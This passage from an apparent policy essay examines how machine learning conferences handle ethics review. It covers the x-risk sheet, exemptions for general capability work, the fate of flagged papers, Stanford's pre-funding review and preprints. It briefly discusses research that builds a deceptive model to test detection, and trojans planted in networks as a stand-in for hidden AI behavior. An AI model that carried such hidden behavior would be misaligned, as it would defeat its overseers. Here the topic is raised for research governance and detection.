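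The team has good answers. The harm is confined to a model that is never released, the detection method can be published without the recipe for the deception, and computer security researchers have long planted flaws to learn how to find them. A careful ethics reviewer would presumably accept these points, but the team has to use part of its reply to make them. A test of purpose would help the team, since its primary goal is plainly detection, whereas a test based on what the model does counts against the team.

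### The risk-analysis sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed a form that would have drawn out the difference between the last two papers. X-risk is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They start from a standard formula in safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical plant can lower the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Risk is the product of these three factors, which engineers sometimes divide by the ability to cope with an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that people's ability to cope might be zero after losing control of a powerful AI system, which makes the risk infinite. They call the equation notional, so the infinity is only an illustration,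 but the point is sound. The NeurIPS standard, which requires authors to reduce a risk but not eliminate it, is reasonable for harms that society can repair but poor for those it cannot.

Their form, the x-risk sheet, has fifteen questions. The first eight cover the work's long-term effect on advanced AI, such as which dangers it reduces and whether the results depend on strong assumptions. The next six compare progress in safety with progress in general capabilities. In one of these, authors describe a way the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". In another, they tick a box if it helps research towards any of a long list of goals, including efficiency, planning and recursive self-improvement. The last question is for comments.

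The team with the self-improving agents would have to tick that box, whatever it said about the size of the gain, while the team with the deceptive model could probably leave it blank. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in an example for a similar study on detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a neural network. They presented trojans as a small-scale version of the hidden behavior that advanced AI might develop. As a drawback, they noted that reliable detection might lead armies to trust AI more.

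Two of their five worked examples also show the sheet's weakness. In one, they admit that their work, which made a popular software library generate text more efficiently, contributes to general capabilities, but they judge the effect minor and leave the box unticked. In the other, on a mathematical proof that AI systems tend to seek power, they answer "N/A" to the question of how the work might hasten danger. If the form's inventors skip its hardest question in a model answer, busy researchers will probably skip it too. One defense of such forms is that researchers can exploit vague claims and personal influence more easily than specific questions. That seems a good reason to ask specific questions, but it doesn't show that researchers will answer them candidly.

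A more serious limit is that Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the sheet for researchers analyzing their own safety papers. Its first question is about how the work is meant to reduce existential risk. Researchers who develop a faster training method have no such intention and no reason to fill it in. A conference could use only the six questions on capabilities, but it would then be asking thousands of researchers for evidence against their own papers.

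The idea got some early support. The organizers of a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on machine learning safety offered $50,000 in prizes for papers that explained well how they related to existential risk. Unlike a checklist, prizes reward candor, but they attract people who already care about the subject. The sheet does not seem to have caught on. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook has no comparable question, and neither do the ethics rules of ICML or ICLR.

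Hendrycks and Mazeika also warned against requiring a direct link between a piece of research and a particular failure, since accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, including competition, haste and a poor safety culture. They were defending safety research, whose benefits are often indirect, but the same reasoning applies to harm, and reviewers could use it without any form. A reviewer who follows the Safety clause looks for a foreseeable path from one paper to an injury, and most papers that bring uncontrollable AI closer will not have such a path.

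## Why general capability work passes ethics review

General capability work passes ethics review partly because ICML and NeurIPS tell researchers who submit general methods, such as one that makes every model cheaper to train, that they need not look very hard for possible harms. Both conferences have loosened the wording of their instructions over the years.

### How the rules exempt general methods

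ICML's 2024 *Publication Ethics* required authors to explain their decisions and possible mitigations whenever their methods, applications or data carried risks. The organizers softened this passage in the 2025 edition and kept the new wording for 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | Risks "associated with" the work | Risks "directly associated with" the work |
| Mitigation | Expected | Strongly encouraged "whenever feasible" |
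| Papers on weapons and similar applications | Must discuss the risks and recommend ways to reduce them | Must discuss the risks; recommendations are optional |
| General-purpose methods | No special treatment | Authors need not fully address risks from "unforeseeable or speculative" uses |

The clause in the last row covers only unforeseeable or speculative uses, and a reviewer could argue that faster AI progress is neither. If authors promise cheaper training in their abstract, they certainly foresaw at least that consequence. But they could cite the first row and answer that any danger depends on who trains which model, and is therefore not directly associated with their method.

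The 2026 NeurIPS checklist exempts generic training algorithms through an example. A paper that improves the quality of image generators may reasonably mention deepfakes (fabricated images or videos of real people), but a paper on a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks does not need to mention that people could use the algorithm to train deepfake generators faster.

The example dates from 2021, when NeurIPS put it next to a warning that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts". Authors also had to point out any direct path to harm they saw, even if the harm was not specific to their work. The 2026 template still asks about direct paths to harm but drops the warning and the requirement to report harms that are not specific to the work. That requirement was the part most likely to cover general capability work, whose harms are almost never specific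 to one paper.

These exemptions have a sensible purpose, since the inventor of a sorting algorithm cannot list everything that people might sort.

### The stock sentence

ICML's paper template includes a ready-made impact statement. In the 2025 template, the organizers told authors that this sentence "will suffice" in many cases, namely where the consequences are "well established when advancing the field of Machine Learning". ICML's 2026 call omits "will suffice" and corrects a grammatical error in the sentence, but authors may still copy it verbatim.

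General capability work easily meets the condition for using the stock sentence. A harm that the whole field contributes to is almost by definition well established, so authors can use the stock sentence for it. If they think the harm is too remote to be well established, they can rely on the clause about speculative uses. They have to write their own statement only when a harm is both foreseeable and unfamiliar.

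No published count seems to exist of how many ICML papers contain the sentence, although a short script could produce one from the proceedings. The closest evidence comes from EMNLP, a sister conference of ACL, which published the checklists of all its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 3,214 papers with their checklists and found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. They rated 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" as poor, often because they were very short or empty. About 6% of the checklists contained logical contradictions.

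Some of the dismissals must be correct, since a paper on the grammar of an extinct language may carry no risk. But authors had some reason to prefer a "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis that found papers with more "yes" answers on an earlier checklist were accepted more often.

### What the flag categories catch

Suppose ICML receives two papers. One releases camera footage from a railway station, in which the team tracked each passenger from camera to camera. The other describes a training method that reaches the usual accuracy at 20% lower cost. A reviewer checks both against the six categories on ICML's form.

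| Category | Station footage | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | Tracking may fail more often for some groups | Nothing |
| Inappropriate applications | Police or employers could follow people | The paper names no application |
| Responsible research practice | The passengers did not consent | No human subjects |
| Privacy and security | Faces identify people | Nothing |
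| Legal compliance | Data protection law, and the EU AI Act's rules on biometric data | Possible copyright in the text used for test runs |
| Research integrity | Nothing | Nothing |

The reviewer can flag the footage in five categories and the method in one. That one flag would concern the text the team tested the method on rather than what the method does. If the team repeated its runs on licensed text, the reviewer could not flag the method in any category.

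Conferences built these categories around people in datasets, people affected by an application, and laws that protect both. The EU AI Act's list of banned practices, which ICML reprints for authors, has the same focus. All eight entries are ways of using AI on people, such as scoring their social behavior or inferring their emotions at work.

Reviewers notice efficiency gains. The NeurIPS checklist includes a question about how much compute the experiments needed, and a paper on more efficient training usually gives the saving in its abstract. That number matters for general capabilities, but reviewers count it among the paper's strengths. General capability work therefore fails the first of the five conditions, that the rule covers the work.

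### An invented example: a method that cuts training cost by 20%

A conference could try to close this gap by requiring ethics review for any paper that contributes too much to dangerous progress. An example with invented numbers shows why that would be difficult.

Suppose that the only obstacle to an uncontrollable AI system is money, and that developers could afford to train one if better methods cut the cost to a thousandth of today's. The team with the training method has cut it by 20%. Savings of this kind multiply, so two such methods leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the original cost, and 31 of them leave

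0.8³¹ ≈ 0.001,

which is one thousandth. The team has therefore covered 1/31, or about 3.2%, of the distance. That is a lot for one paper.

Now suppose a rival group would have published the same method six months later, and the method stays in use for ten years. The team's paper then makes training cheaper than it would otherwise have been for only six of those 120 months, or one twentieth of the time. If the team counts only that difference, its share falls to 3.2% / 20 ≈ 0.16%.

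If the conference required ethics review for any paper that covers more than 5% of the distance, the team's paper would stay under the limit with or without the rival, and so would 30 more like it. By the time the last one appeared, training would cost a thousandth of what it did, and no ethics reviewer would have read any of the 31.

Discounting for rivals also leaves most of the fall in cost unassigned. If each of the 31 teams had a rival six months behind, each could truthfully put its own share at 0.16%. These shares add up to about 5% of the fall, so no team would have to take responsibility for the other 95%.

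Most real papers save much less than 20%. If each saved 2%, about 342 would be enough, which is 5% of the 6,552 papers that ICML accepted in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. In practice the field would need more papers, and each one's share would be even smaller, because savings overlap and a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

A lower threshold of 0.1%, with no discount for rivals, would require ethics review of every paper that cuts training cost by about 0.7% or more. That would probably be a sizable part of the program, and ICML had 56 ethics reviewers in 2026.

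The thousandfold distance also matters. If costs had to fall only tenfold, about ten such methods would be enough. Each would cover roughly a tenth of the distance and exceed the 5% limit, unless the paper cited a rival method, which would cut its share to 0.5%. A threshold might therefore work close to the danger point, but the organizers would have to know how close they were, and nobody knows that.

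### "Someone else would publish it anyway"

The rival in the example illustrates a common defense of capability research, that a discovery is replaceable because another group would soon make it. Another group often would. ICML alone had 76,159 authors in 2026, many of whom must be working on the same problems, and a researcher who withheld a training trick would often see it in someone else's paper within a year.

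The replaceability defense is weaker as an excuse than as a prediction, partly because it assumes the rival does nothing with the time saved. A rival who reads the team's paper can drop the problem and start on the next one. How much this speeds up later work depends on how the methods relate to each other. If they are independent and rivals are pursuing all of them in parallel, the paper may have almost no effect on the final date. If each of the 31 methods builds on the one before, and each step takes six months less than it otherwise would, the last one arrives 31 × 6 = 186 months earlier, or fifteen and a half years. The true effect is presumably between these extremes, and a researcher who cites replaceability should be able to estimate it roughly.

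The replaceability defense excuses a team for publishing because a rival would publish anyway, but the rival can offer the same excuse. This reasoning holds only while neither team expects colleagues to disapprove. A professional norm would apply to both teams, so the defense assumes that the norm it is used to argue against does not exist.

Ethics reviewers would be unlikely to accept the argument for the station footage either, even though many other groups could film passengers. They would ask what this team did about consent.

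The defense that a rival would develop the method anyway is strongest when the rival does not care about the conference's norms. If a company would develop the same method and keep it secret, a team that doesn't publish it at ICML delays only the people who read ICML papers, including safety researchers.

### Benefits, and what the field calls progress

A team can often reduce the harm of a surveillance dataset and keep most of its value, for instance by blurring faces, but nobody can publish a more efficient training method in a form that works only for beneficial uses. The same 20% saving is available to a hospital that trains a diagnostic model, a university group with two graphics cards and a frontier lab. NeurIPS lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among the measures that authors might propose against negative impacts. A team can therefore present an efficiency paper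 as part of the remedy, as one did in 2021 when it offered a more efficient approximation as a way to save energy.

How the benefits divide is partly an empirical matter, and the best historical evidence comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Going sentence by sentence through more than 3,500 in all, they noted every property that the papers presented as desirable.

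| What the 100 papers contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Praise for performance | 96% |
| Praise for generalization (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Praise for efficiency | 84% |
| No mention of any need in society | 68% |
| No mention of possible harm | 98% |

Birhane and colleagues found that efficiency usually meant the ability to scale up. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued using few resources. Many offered evidence that their method allowed larger models or datasets, but none offered evidence that it helped groups with little money or reduced hardware or energy use. This resembles Jevons's paradox, in which people who can use a resource more efficiently end up using more of it. A hypothetical method that cut training costs by 20% would give a lab on a fixed budget 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much training, and a lab that wants the strongest model will probably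 use the extra training rather than spend less.

The most cited papers are not typical, and their authors may have had uses in mind that they didn't write about. Sorting sentences by value also takes judgment, and pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained. They agreed much better on whether it mentioned harm, and a few mistakes there probably wouldn't change the 98% result much.

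All of these papers predate the 2020 impact statement, so their silence reflects what authors wrote when nobody asked them about impact. Papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesizing video were also silent. Reviewers now have categories for such work and flag it, though inconsistently. In 2019, a paper on face swapping could become one of the most cited in the field without mentioning deception. The lack of a category for general capability work may also be temporary.

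A category for capabilities would meet more resistance because the reviewers do this work themselves. ICML requires at least one qualified author of almost every submission to serve as a reviewer, and anyone with four or more submissions must also review. Its topics include optimization and "improved implementation and scalability". A reviewer who flagged a faster training method as dangerous would be questioning much of the work at the conference, possibly including their own next paper.

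Some reviewers also have an employer's interests to consider. Among the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, the share with at least one company author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. Company authors also serve as reviewers, and the larger firms benefit financially from cheaper ways to train models.

A reviewer who objected to general capability work would probably be the only one on the paper to do so. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, read the complete reviews of 25 ICLR submissions that had received an ethics flag. In most cases only one of three to five reviewers raised the concern, while the others discussed technical matters. These were mostly concerns that the review form already names, such as fairness and privacy. A reviewer worried about general capabilities would have to persuade the others of a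 concern the form doesn't name.

### Is a single paper the right unit?

Defenders of the present rules can accept all of this and conclude that ethics review is the wrong tool. A reviewer sees one paper, but the danger comes from many papers combined. A published method also has no effect until someone spends a lot of money training a powerful model with it, and governments can see and regulate the few companies that do. The EU AI Act partly takes this approach. Its rules on general-purpose models apply to the companies that provide them, not to the researcher who found a better optimizer. It would be unfair and useless to hold a doctoral student responsible for the speed of a whole industry because she made training 2% cheaper.

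This is a good argument against a per-paper threshold, and the worked example supports it. It does not settle whether venues can influence general capability work, because professional norms rarely depend on how much each act contributes to a harm. A study done without consent may harm nobody, and reviewers do not ask how much it added to the public's distrust of science. They object because the profession has decided not to do that kind of work.

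ICML applies the same logic to its own affairs. Its organizers randomly assigned reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help from them. According to Kim and colleagues, the outcomes were almost the same, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5% and average scores of 3.31 and 3.32. ICML still rejected hundreds of papers because reviewers connected with them had broken the rules, without having to show that any one review had changed a decision. The comparison is imperfect, since those reviewers had also broken a commitment, and the experiment did not test reviews written entirely by machines.

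These norms were workable because researchers could comply without giving up much. They can ask for consent and write their own reviews. Researchers in optimization cannot stop making training more efficient without leaving their subject, and a norm against efficiency would require most of the program committee to disapprove of their own work. To act on general capability work, a venue would have to single out a kind of work that reviewers can recognize in a submission and that most of them could give up.

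## Whether an ethics flag changes the research

An ethics flag can keep a paper out of a conference, but organizers hope it will also persuade authors to change their work. Earlier studies of ethics review followed papers only until the conference's decision. In September 2026 Nishi and colleagues used ICLR's public archive to follow flagged papers after the conference had rejected them.

### Following flagged papers after rejection

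The team collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and searched the reviews for a ticked ethics box. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 papers, about 5%, which is close to the NeurIPS rate in 2024. The public data for 2021 contain no flags, so the true rate is slightly higher. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of all the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

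Later versions were hard to find because authors often change a paper's title, abstract, co-authors or scope. The team searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly publications, and found 6,618 candidates. They kept the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers, and concluded that 446 pairs were versions of the same project, about a quarter of the 1,857.

For each pair, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They distinguished methods (data, models, evaluations and experimental design) from procedures (such as consent, oversight, access to data and release). They also sorted the papers into five categories.

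| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In the second category, authors discussed a harm or limitation, or softened a claim, but did not change the technical work. In the last three categories (76 papers, or 17%), they took steps such as removing identifying information, obtaining consent, restricting access to data or adding safety tests.

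Nishi and colleagues find it concerning that only 17% changed methods or procedures. However, some authors who changed only the wording may have done everything the reviewer asked. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 asked for a description more often than for a remedy, and authors will mostly make the kind of change that reviewers request.

### Promises that lapse after rejection

Nishi and colleagues attribute the pattern to reviewers losing their leverage. During the discussion period, reviewers can still raise their scores, so authors have a good reason to agree with them. After a rejection, the same reviewers have no say over the paper. The next conference's reviewers may never learn of the concern, and they may not raise it themselves, since two committees rarely flag the same paper.

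The team read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover a range of outcomes. The research seemed to have changed in 11 cases and had not changed in eight. In the other six, the authors had already been following the practice in question. Authors often replied to the ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions that were missing from the later version. Others treated the criticism as a dispute about the conventions of their field. In at least one case, the reviewer who pressed the ethical point gave the paper a 6, while the reviewers who did not flag it gave the paper a 4 or a 5. Authors in that position improve their chances at the next conference by answering the technical objections.

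The study does not count the dropped concessions, and its 25 cases are not a random sample, so "often" cannot be turned into a rate. The nearest figure is for accepted papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for researchers, cites an audit which found that ICLR 2025 authors made an average of 11.8 promises per paper in their replies to reviewers and broke about a quarter of them in the final version. Missing experiments were among the most common failures. If authors drop promises even when their paper appears next to the public reviews, they probably drop more after a rejection.

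The team also invited 25 researchers to interviews, and three agreed. One said that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers" and described adding tables and metrics. Another cut the disputed part of the paper, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. This researcher still considered the main criticism a matter of presentation. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

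These researchers saw peer review as a filter on what gets published, not as advice on what to study. None of them is quoted describing an ethical promise they made and later dropped. The evidence for that part of the explanation therefore comes from the review histories, which are also consistent with more innocent causes, such as a new audience or a shorter page limit.

### How far to trust the 17%

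The study probably understates the effect of flags because it covers only papers that reappeared in public. As Nishi and colleagues acknowledge, it misses authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. No later version turned up for 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. If 5% of these had been abandoned because of the flag, that would add 71 cases of real change and raise their share from 17% to 28% (147 of 517).

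The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, which ICLR presumably accepted. Reviewers had the most influence over these papers because their authors could upload a revision before the decision.

Many flags are mistaken, and authors have no reason to change anything in response to a mistaken flag. A rough guess, based on the 2021 NeurIPS reviews, is that 35% of the ICLR flags were unfounded. If so, and if none of those authors changed anything, the 76 papers that changed would be 26% of the remaining 290.

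The time available for revision also limits what a team can change. The newest flags, from 2026, make up 44% of the total, and a team that resubmitted its rejected paper straight to ICML that year had only days to revise it. That was enough time to add a paragraph about consent but hardly enough to collect the data again.

One reason the 17% may be too high is that authors can add a safety test or seek approval for reasons unrelated to the flag. The study has no comparison group of unflagged resubmissions, which would show how often this happens.

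Authors are also reluctant to redo work when the criticism has nothing to do with ethics. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021) reports that authors changed their manuscripts in response to 81.8% of reviewers' comments. They almost always complied when asked to discuss limitations (97.3%), but only about half the time when a reviewer found a problem with the methodology (51.6%), and less often when a reviewer wanted other or additional analyses (37.2%). Nishi and colleagues are therefore probably observing a general reluctance to repeat finished research, which takes more work than revising the text.

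Even on the more generous assumptions, most flagged papers keep the same methods and procedures. The third of the five conditions, that a breach has consequences, holds only in that authors spend some time on a reply.

### Changes that happen before anyone reviews a paper

Researchers can also change or drop a project long before it reaches a conference. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, but none did so proactively. They did so when they had to fill in a form, such as a grant application, an institutional review board request or a conference ethics statement. One said that conference statements prompt people to think about these issues when writing, not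 when designing studies.

However, 13 of the 20 said that a bad experience had influenced their later decisions. Some adjusted a project or consulted experts, and three ended a project or gave up an idea. One changed research topics after commenters on Reddit pointed out something she had not thought about. A doctoral student's supervisor turned down an idea because it could have harmful uses.

In these two cases the pressure came from the public and from a supervisor. A supervisor steering a student away from a topic is one sign that the topic has become disreputable, and here it happened without any conference rule. The evidence is weak because the sample is small and, as Do and colleagues note, people may exaggerate their concern in an interview. But it does show that researchers sometimes drop work on ethical grounds, which a study of published papers would miss.

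Two interviewees realized only after publication that their work had caused problems. They wanted to tell readers, but found they would have to retract the paper or add a lot of new material. Do and colleagues suggest that venues accept reports on projects that researchers changed or cancelled because of the projects' effects on society. A researcher who gives up a project currently loses a publication, and such a report would replace it. These reports would also supply some of the cases that Nishi and colleagues could not find.

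### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) examines some projects before they begin. It started in 2020 with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and the design decisions that will reduce them. The organizers added the requirement to describe design decisions because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. After the institute chooses proposals on merit, at least two faculty members from different fields read each one. The institute does not release the money until this review is complete.

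In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first year of the review process they had designed. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every project.

Some responses were more substantive than others. After the panel asked whether AI tutors might replace teachers, the team building them committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present. A team developing workplace stress sensors, which employers could use for surveillance, promised to explain the privacy protections in all its papers. Nishi and colleagues would probably have classified that promise as a change in wording.

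Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. In interviews with 16 researchers, four named a concrete change, and one of them had rebuilt the project around privacy. Six said it was too early to tell but expected an influence, and five reported no change. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments could have led to changes, but the data were already collected.

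The four out of 16 are not directly comparable with the 17% at ICLR, because most of the Stanford projects had raised little concern and the researchers were describing their own behavior. Bernstein and colleagues also did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because of the ethics review. The survey shows that researchers tolerate early review and often find it useful, but it is still unclear how much the review changes their work.

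The process has continued, and Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a letter to the US National Science Foundation that it had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering more than $67 million in funding. The most common risks were bias (80% of projects) and deliberate misuse (61%), and loss of control is not among the common risks listed. The letter does not give the number of projects that changed or lost their funding. One team that planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realized that others could use its tool to develop poisons. The team consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel, which led the panel to develop a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

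The panel's influence on funding may also have grown. The Stanford Daily described the panel's role as analyzing a proposal's consequences, not deciding whether to fund it, but Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

### What each reviewer can still influence

| | Before funding, as at Stanford | After completion, as at a conference |
|---|---|---|
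| What can still change | The question, the data, the partners and the design | The wording, the release plan, some tests and occasionally the data |
| What the reviewer can withhold | A recommendation to release the grant | A higher score, or a favorable report to the people who decide |
| When this leverage ends | When the money arrives | When the conference announces its decision |
| Who has to take part | Applicants for that grant | Everyone who submits a paper |

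Both kinds of reviewer get promises from researchers who want something, and both lose their leverage once the researchers have it. Promises made to the Stanford panel are easier to keep, because a team that has not yet collected data can ask people for consent with little extra work, while a team with a finished dataset may have to start again. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask researchers for annual updates, which would also let the panel check whether they kept their promises.

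Early reviewers know less about what the project will produce. One of Do and colleagues' interviewees released a demonstration that received over a million adversarial inputs, and said the team had never expected so many people to try it. A panel reading the grant proposal would probably not have expected it either. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) also warns that advance approval has become a tick-box exercise for some researchers, and recommends a further review after the research is done. Early and late review catch different problems, so a field would ideally have both.

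Review before funding can work on a larger scale than one university. The European Union's Horizon 2020 program reviewed the ethics of every proposal it considered funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. But this kind of review reaches only people who need the money. HAI's 2026 grants are worth up to $75,000 each, and a company that pays for its own research has no reason to apply. Funders also have interests of their own. Another of Do and colleagues' interviewees had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and said this was "kind of why they were funding us".

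Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences could review research plans early, and accept a full paper only if its authors had submitted a plan beforehand. This would combine the wide reach of conferences with the early review that funders can do. However, ICML already has very few ethics reviewers for its submissions, and they would have more plans than papers to read, because many plans never become papers. Researchers may also hesitate to show unpublished ideas to potential rivals.

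### Should authors disclose earlier flags?

Nishi and colleagues mainly recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag, its category, and whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer at the new venue could then assess it. Ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier review, the scores or the name of the previous venue.

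There is good reason to keep ethics flags secret, because an open record would probably hurt authors whose flags were mistaken. Several computing conferences have asked authors to declare a paper's earlier submissions, and authors feared that this would bias reviewers. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, 2020) tested this in a randomized trial in which 133 novice reviewers assessed 19 papers. It found that reviewers were biased against papers they knew a similar venue had rejected. Novices make up a large part of the reviewer pool at machine learning conferences, so public flags would probably cause a similar bias there.

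The extra work for ethics reviewers looks manageable. Of the 1,100 papers flagged at ICLR in 2026, about 820 would have been rejected or withdrawn at the average rate for flagged papers. If a quarter of those went to ICML, the share that Nishi and colleagues could trace to a later version, each of ICML's 56 ethics reviewers would get three or four papers. If all 820 did, each would get about 15. Conferences could reduce the load and protect authors from careless flags by requiring disclosure only when an ethics reviewer or chair had confirmed the concern.

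Enforcement is a bigger problem. Even with ICLR's public archive, Nishi and colleagues had to read 601 pairs of papers to find 446 matches. A conference could not easily catch an author who failed to disclose a flag from NeurIPS, where reviews of rejected papers normally stay private. Conferences would have to share records, as ICML already offers to do for people who violate its peer-review ethics, and decide when a paper with a new title, scope and co-authors is still the same paper. If only some venues took part, authors would have another reason to pick a lenient one.

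A disclosure rule could also make reviewers more hesitant to flag papers, because the next conference would then learn of the flag. But authors would have a reason to fix a problem instead of hoping that the next reviewers miss it, an incentive the present system lacks.

Of the proposals so far, disclosure would do the most for the fourth of the five conditions, that the consequences follow the work elsewhere. But the consequences would affect the paper but not the researcher's reputation, because colleagues would never hear about the flag. Confidential disclosure might get more problems fixed without making any kind of research disreputable. It would also not affect general capability work, which reviewers rarely flag.

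## Preprints and social media as ways around peer review

Authors can reach readers without having a paper accepted at a conference. Machine learning researchers mostly do this through arXiv, a free preprint server that holds nearly 3 million manuscripts, mainly in computing, physics and mathematics (Library Learning Space, 2026).

### What arXiv checks

Volunteer moderators look at each submission before arXiv makes it public. In *moderating principles* (2022), one of them described the job as triage, in which a moderator checks that the document is a scholarly article and belongs in the section its authors chose. The moderator wrote that there is "essentially no quality control", because a preprint server exists to distribute papers rather than vet them.

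*Policies for specific content types* lists what arXiv usually declines, mostly formats such as slides, posters and patent applications. It has no entry for dangerous research. A complete article on a method that cuts the cost of training every model by 20% would pass easily if submitted to the right section.

After moderation, arXiv announces the paper in its mailings and gives it a permanent identifier, as *Availability of submissions* explains. Other authors can cite the paper from that day. arXiv treats announced papers as part of the permanent scholarly record, so if NeurIPS withdrew a published paper under its Code of Ethics, the preprint would normally stay online.

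### What the conferences allow

The 2026 NeurIPS template has a preprint setting that prints the authors' names and the footer "Preprint. Work in progress." Authors may distribute this version as they like, provided they do not name the conference. Readers cannot tell from the footer whether NeurIPS is reviewing the paper, has rejected it or never received it.

Under its 2026 instructions, ICML does not count copies of a submission elsewhere on the internet as a breach of anonymity, and it asks reviewers not to look for them. ICML makes only accepted papers public, so an author can leave a rejected paper's preprint online with no sign of the rejection.

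Other venues have been stricter. *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) describes an ACL rule that barred authors from posting a paper online between one month before the deadline and the end of review. CVPR barred them from advertising submissions on social media for a similar period, and a few engineering venues did not allow preprints before acceptance. These rules protect anonymous review, but they don't keep a paper from the public after the decision.

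### How many papers are public before the decision

Rastogi and colleagues searched arXiv for all 5,361 submissions to ICML 2021 and found that authors had posted 1,934 of them (36%) before the end of the review process. For EC, a smaller conference on economics and computation, they searched the internet by hand and found 183 of 498 papers (37%).

These counts are five years old, and arXiv has grown quickly since. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The share of conference papers on arXiv may not have risen, however, because ICML's submissions also more than quadrupled between 2021 and 2026.

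Rastogi and colleagues also asked ICML's reviewers, in an anonymous one-question survey, whether they had deliberately searched for a paper assigned to them. Of the 753 who answered, 269 (36%) said yes. Only 16% of reviewers answered, and if none of the others had searched, the true share would be just under 6%. But reviewers who had searched may have been less willing to answer. At EC, where half the reviewers responded, 42% of respondents said they had searched, which makes the ICML figure easier to believe.

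Searching for a paper's preprint may help a reviewer assess its ethics. For example, the preprint may name a defense ministry as the funder, which would help a NeurIPS reviewer apply the weapons clause before the decision. But the norm of anonymous review forbids reviewers to search for the preprint.

### Who reads a preprint

A paper on arXiv may still go unnoticed, even by researchers in its field. Rastogi and colleagues asked ICML reviewers whether they had seen their assigned papers before, outside reviewing. For papers that were on arXiv, reviewers had done so in only 8.4% of cases, although the conference had matched them to the papers by research interest. The share was 10.9% for papers with an author at one of the ten best-represented ranks of institutions and 7.2% for the rest.

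A prominent social media account can change a paper's prospects, or at least pick out papers that will do well. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two X accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that regularly share new preprints with a large audience. Half of the papers appeared there within 24 hours of their release on arXiv, and 95% within a week.

For each shared paper, they looked for one that the accounts had not shared, from the same venue and year, on a similar topic and by similarly well-known authors.

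| | Matched papers | Median citations, shared | Median citations, not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 |

The ratios are about 1.7 and 2.6, a little below the "2-3 times" in the paper's abstract. In the 939 pairs with review scores, the shared and unshared papers scored about the same, and Weissburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the accounts were not simply choosing better papers. When they used the scores to correct for differences that the matching had missed, the estimated effect shrank but did not disappear.

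The correction works only if review scores reflect whatever makes a paper popular, and they probably miss much of it. An account that picks papers people are already excited about would produce the same pattern without causing any citations. Weissburg and colleagues cite two randomized trials in which tweets made no significant difference to citations, though in fields that use social media less than machine learning does. The posts probably cause some of the difference but not all of it.

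The study also leaves open whether a post can make up for a rejection, because both papers in each pair came from the same venue. To find out, someone would have to compare rejected papers that a big account shared with accepted papers that it did not share.

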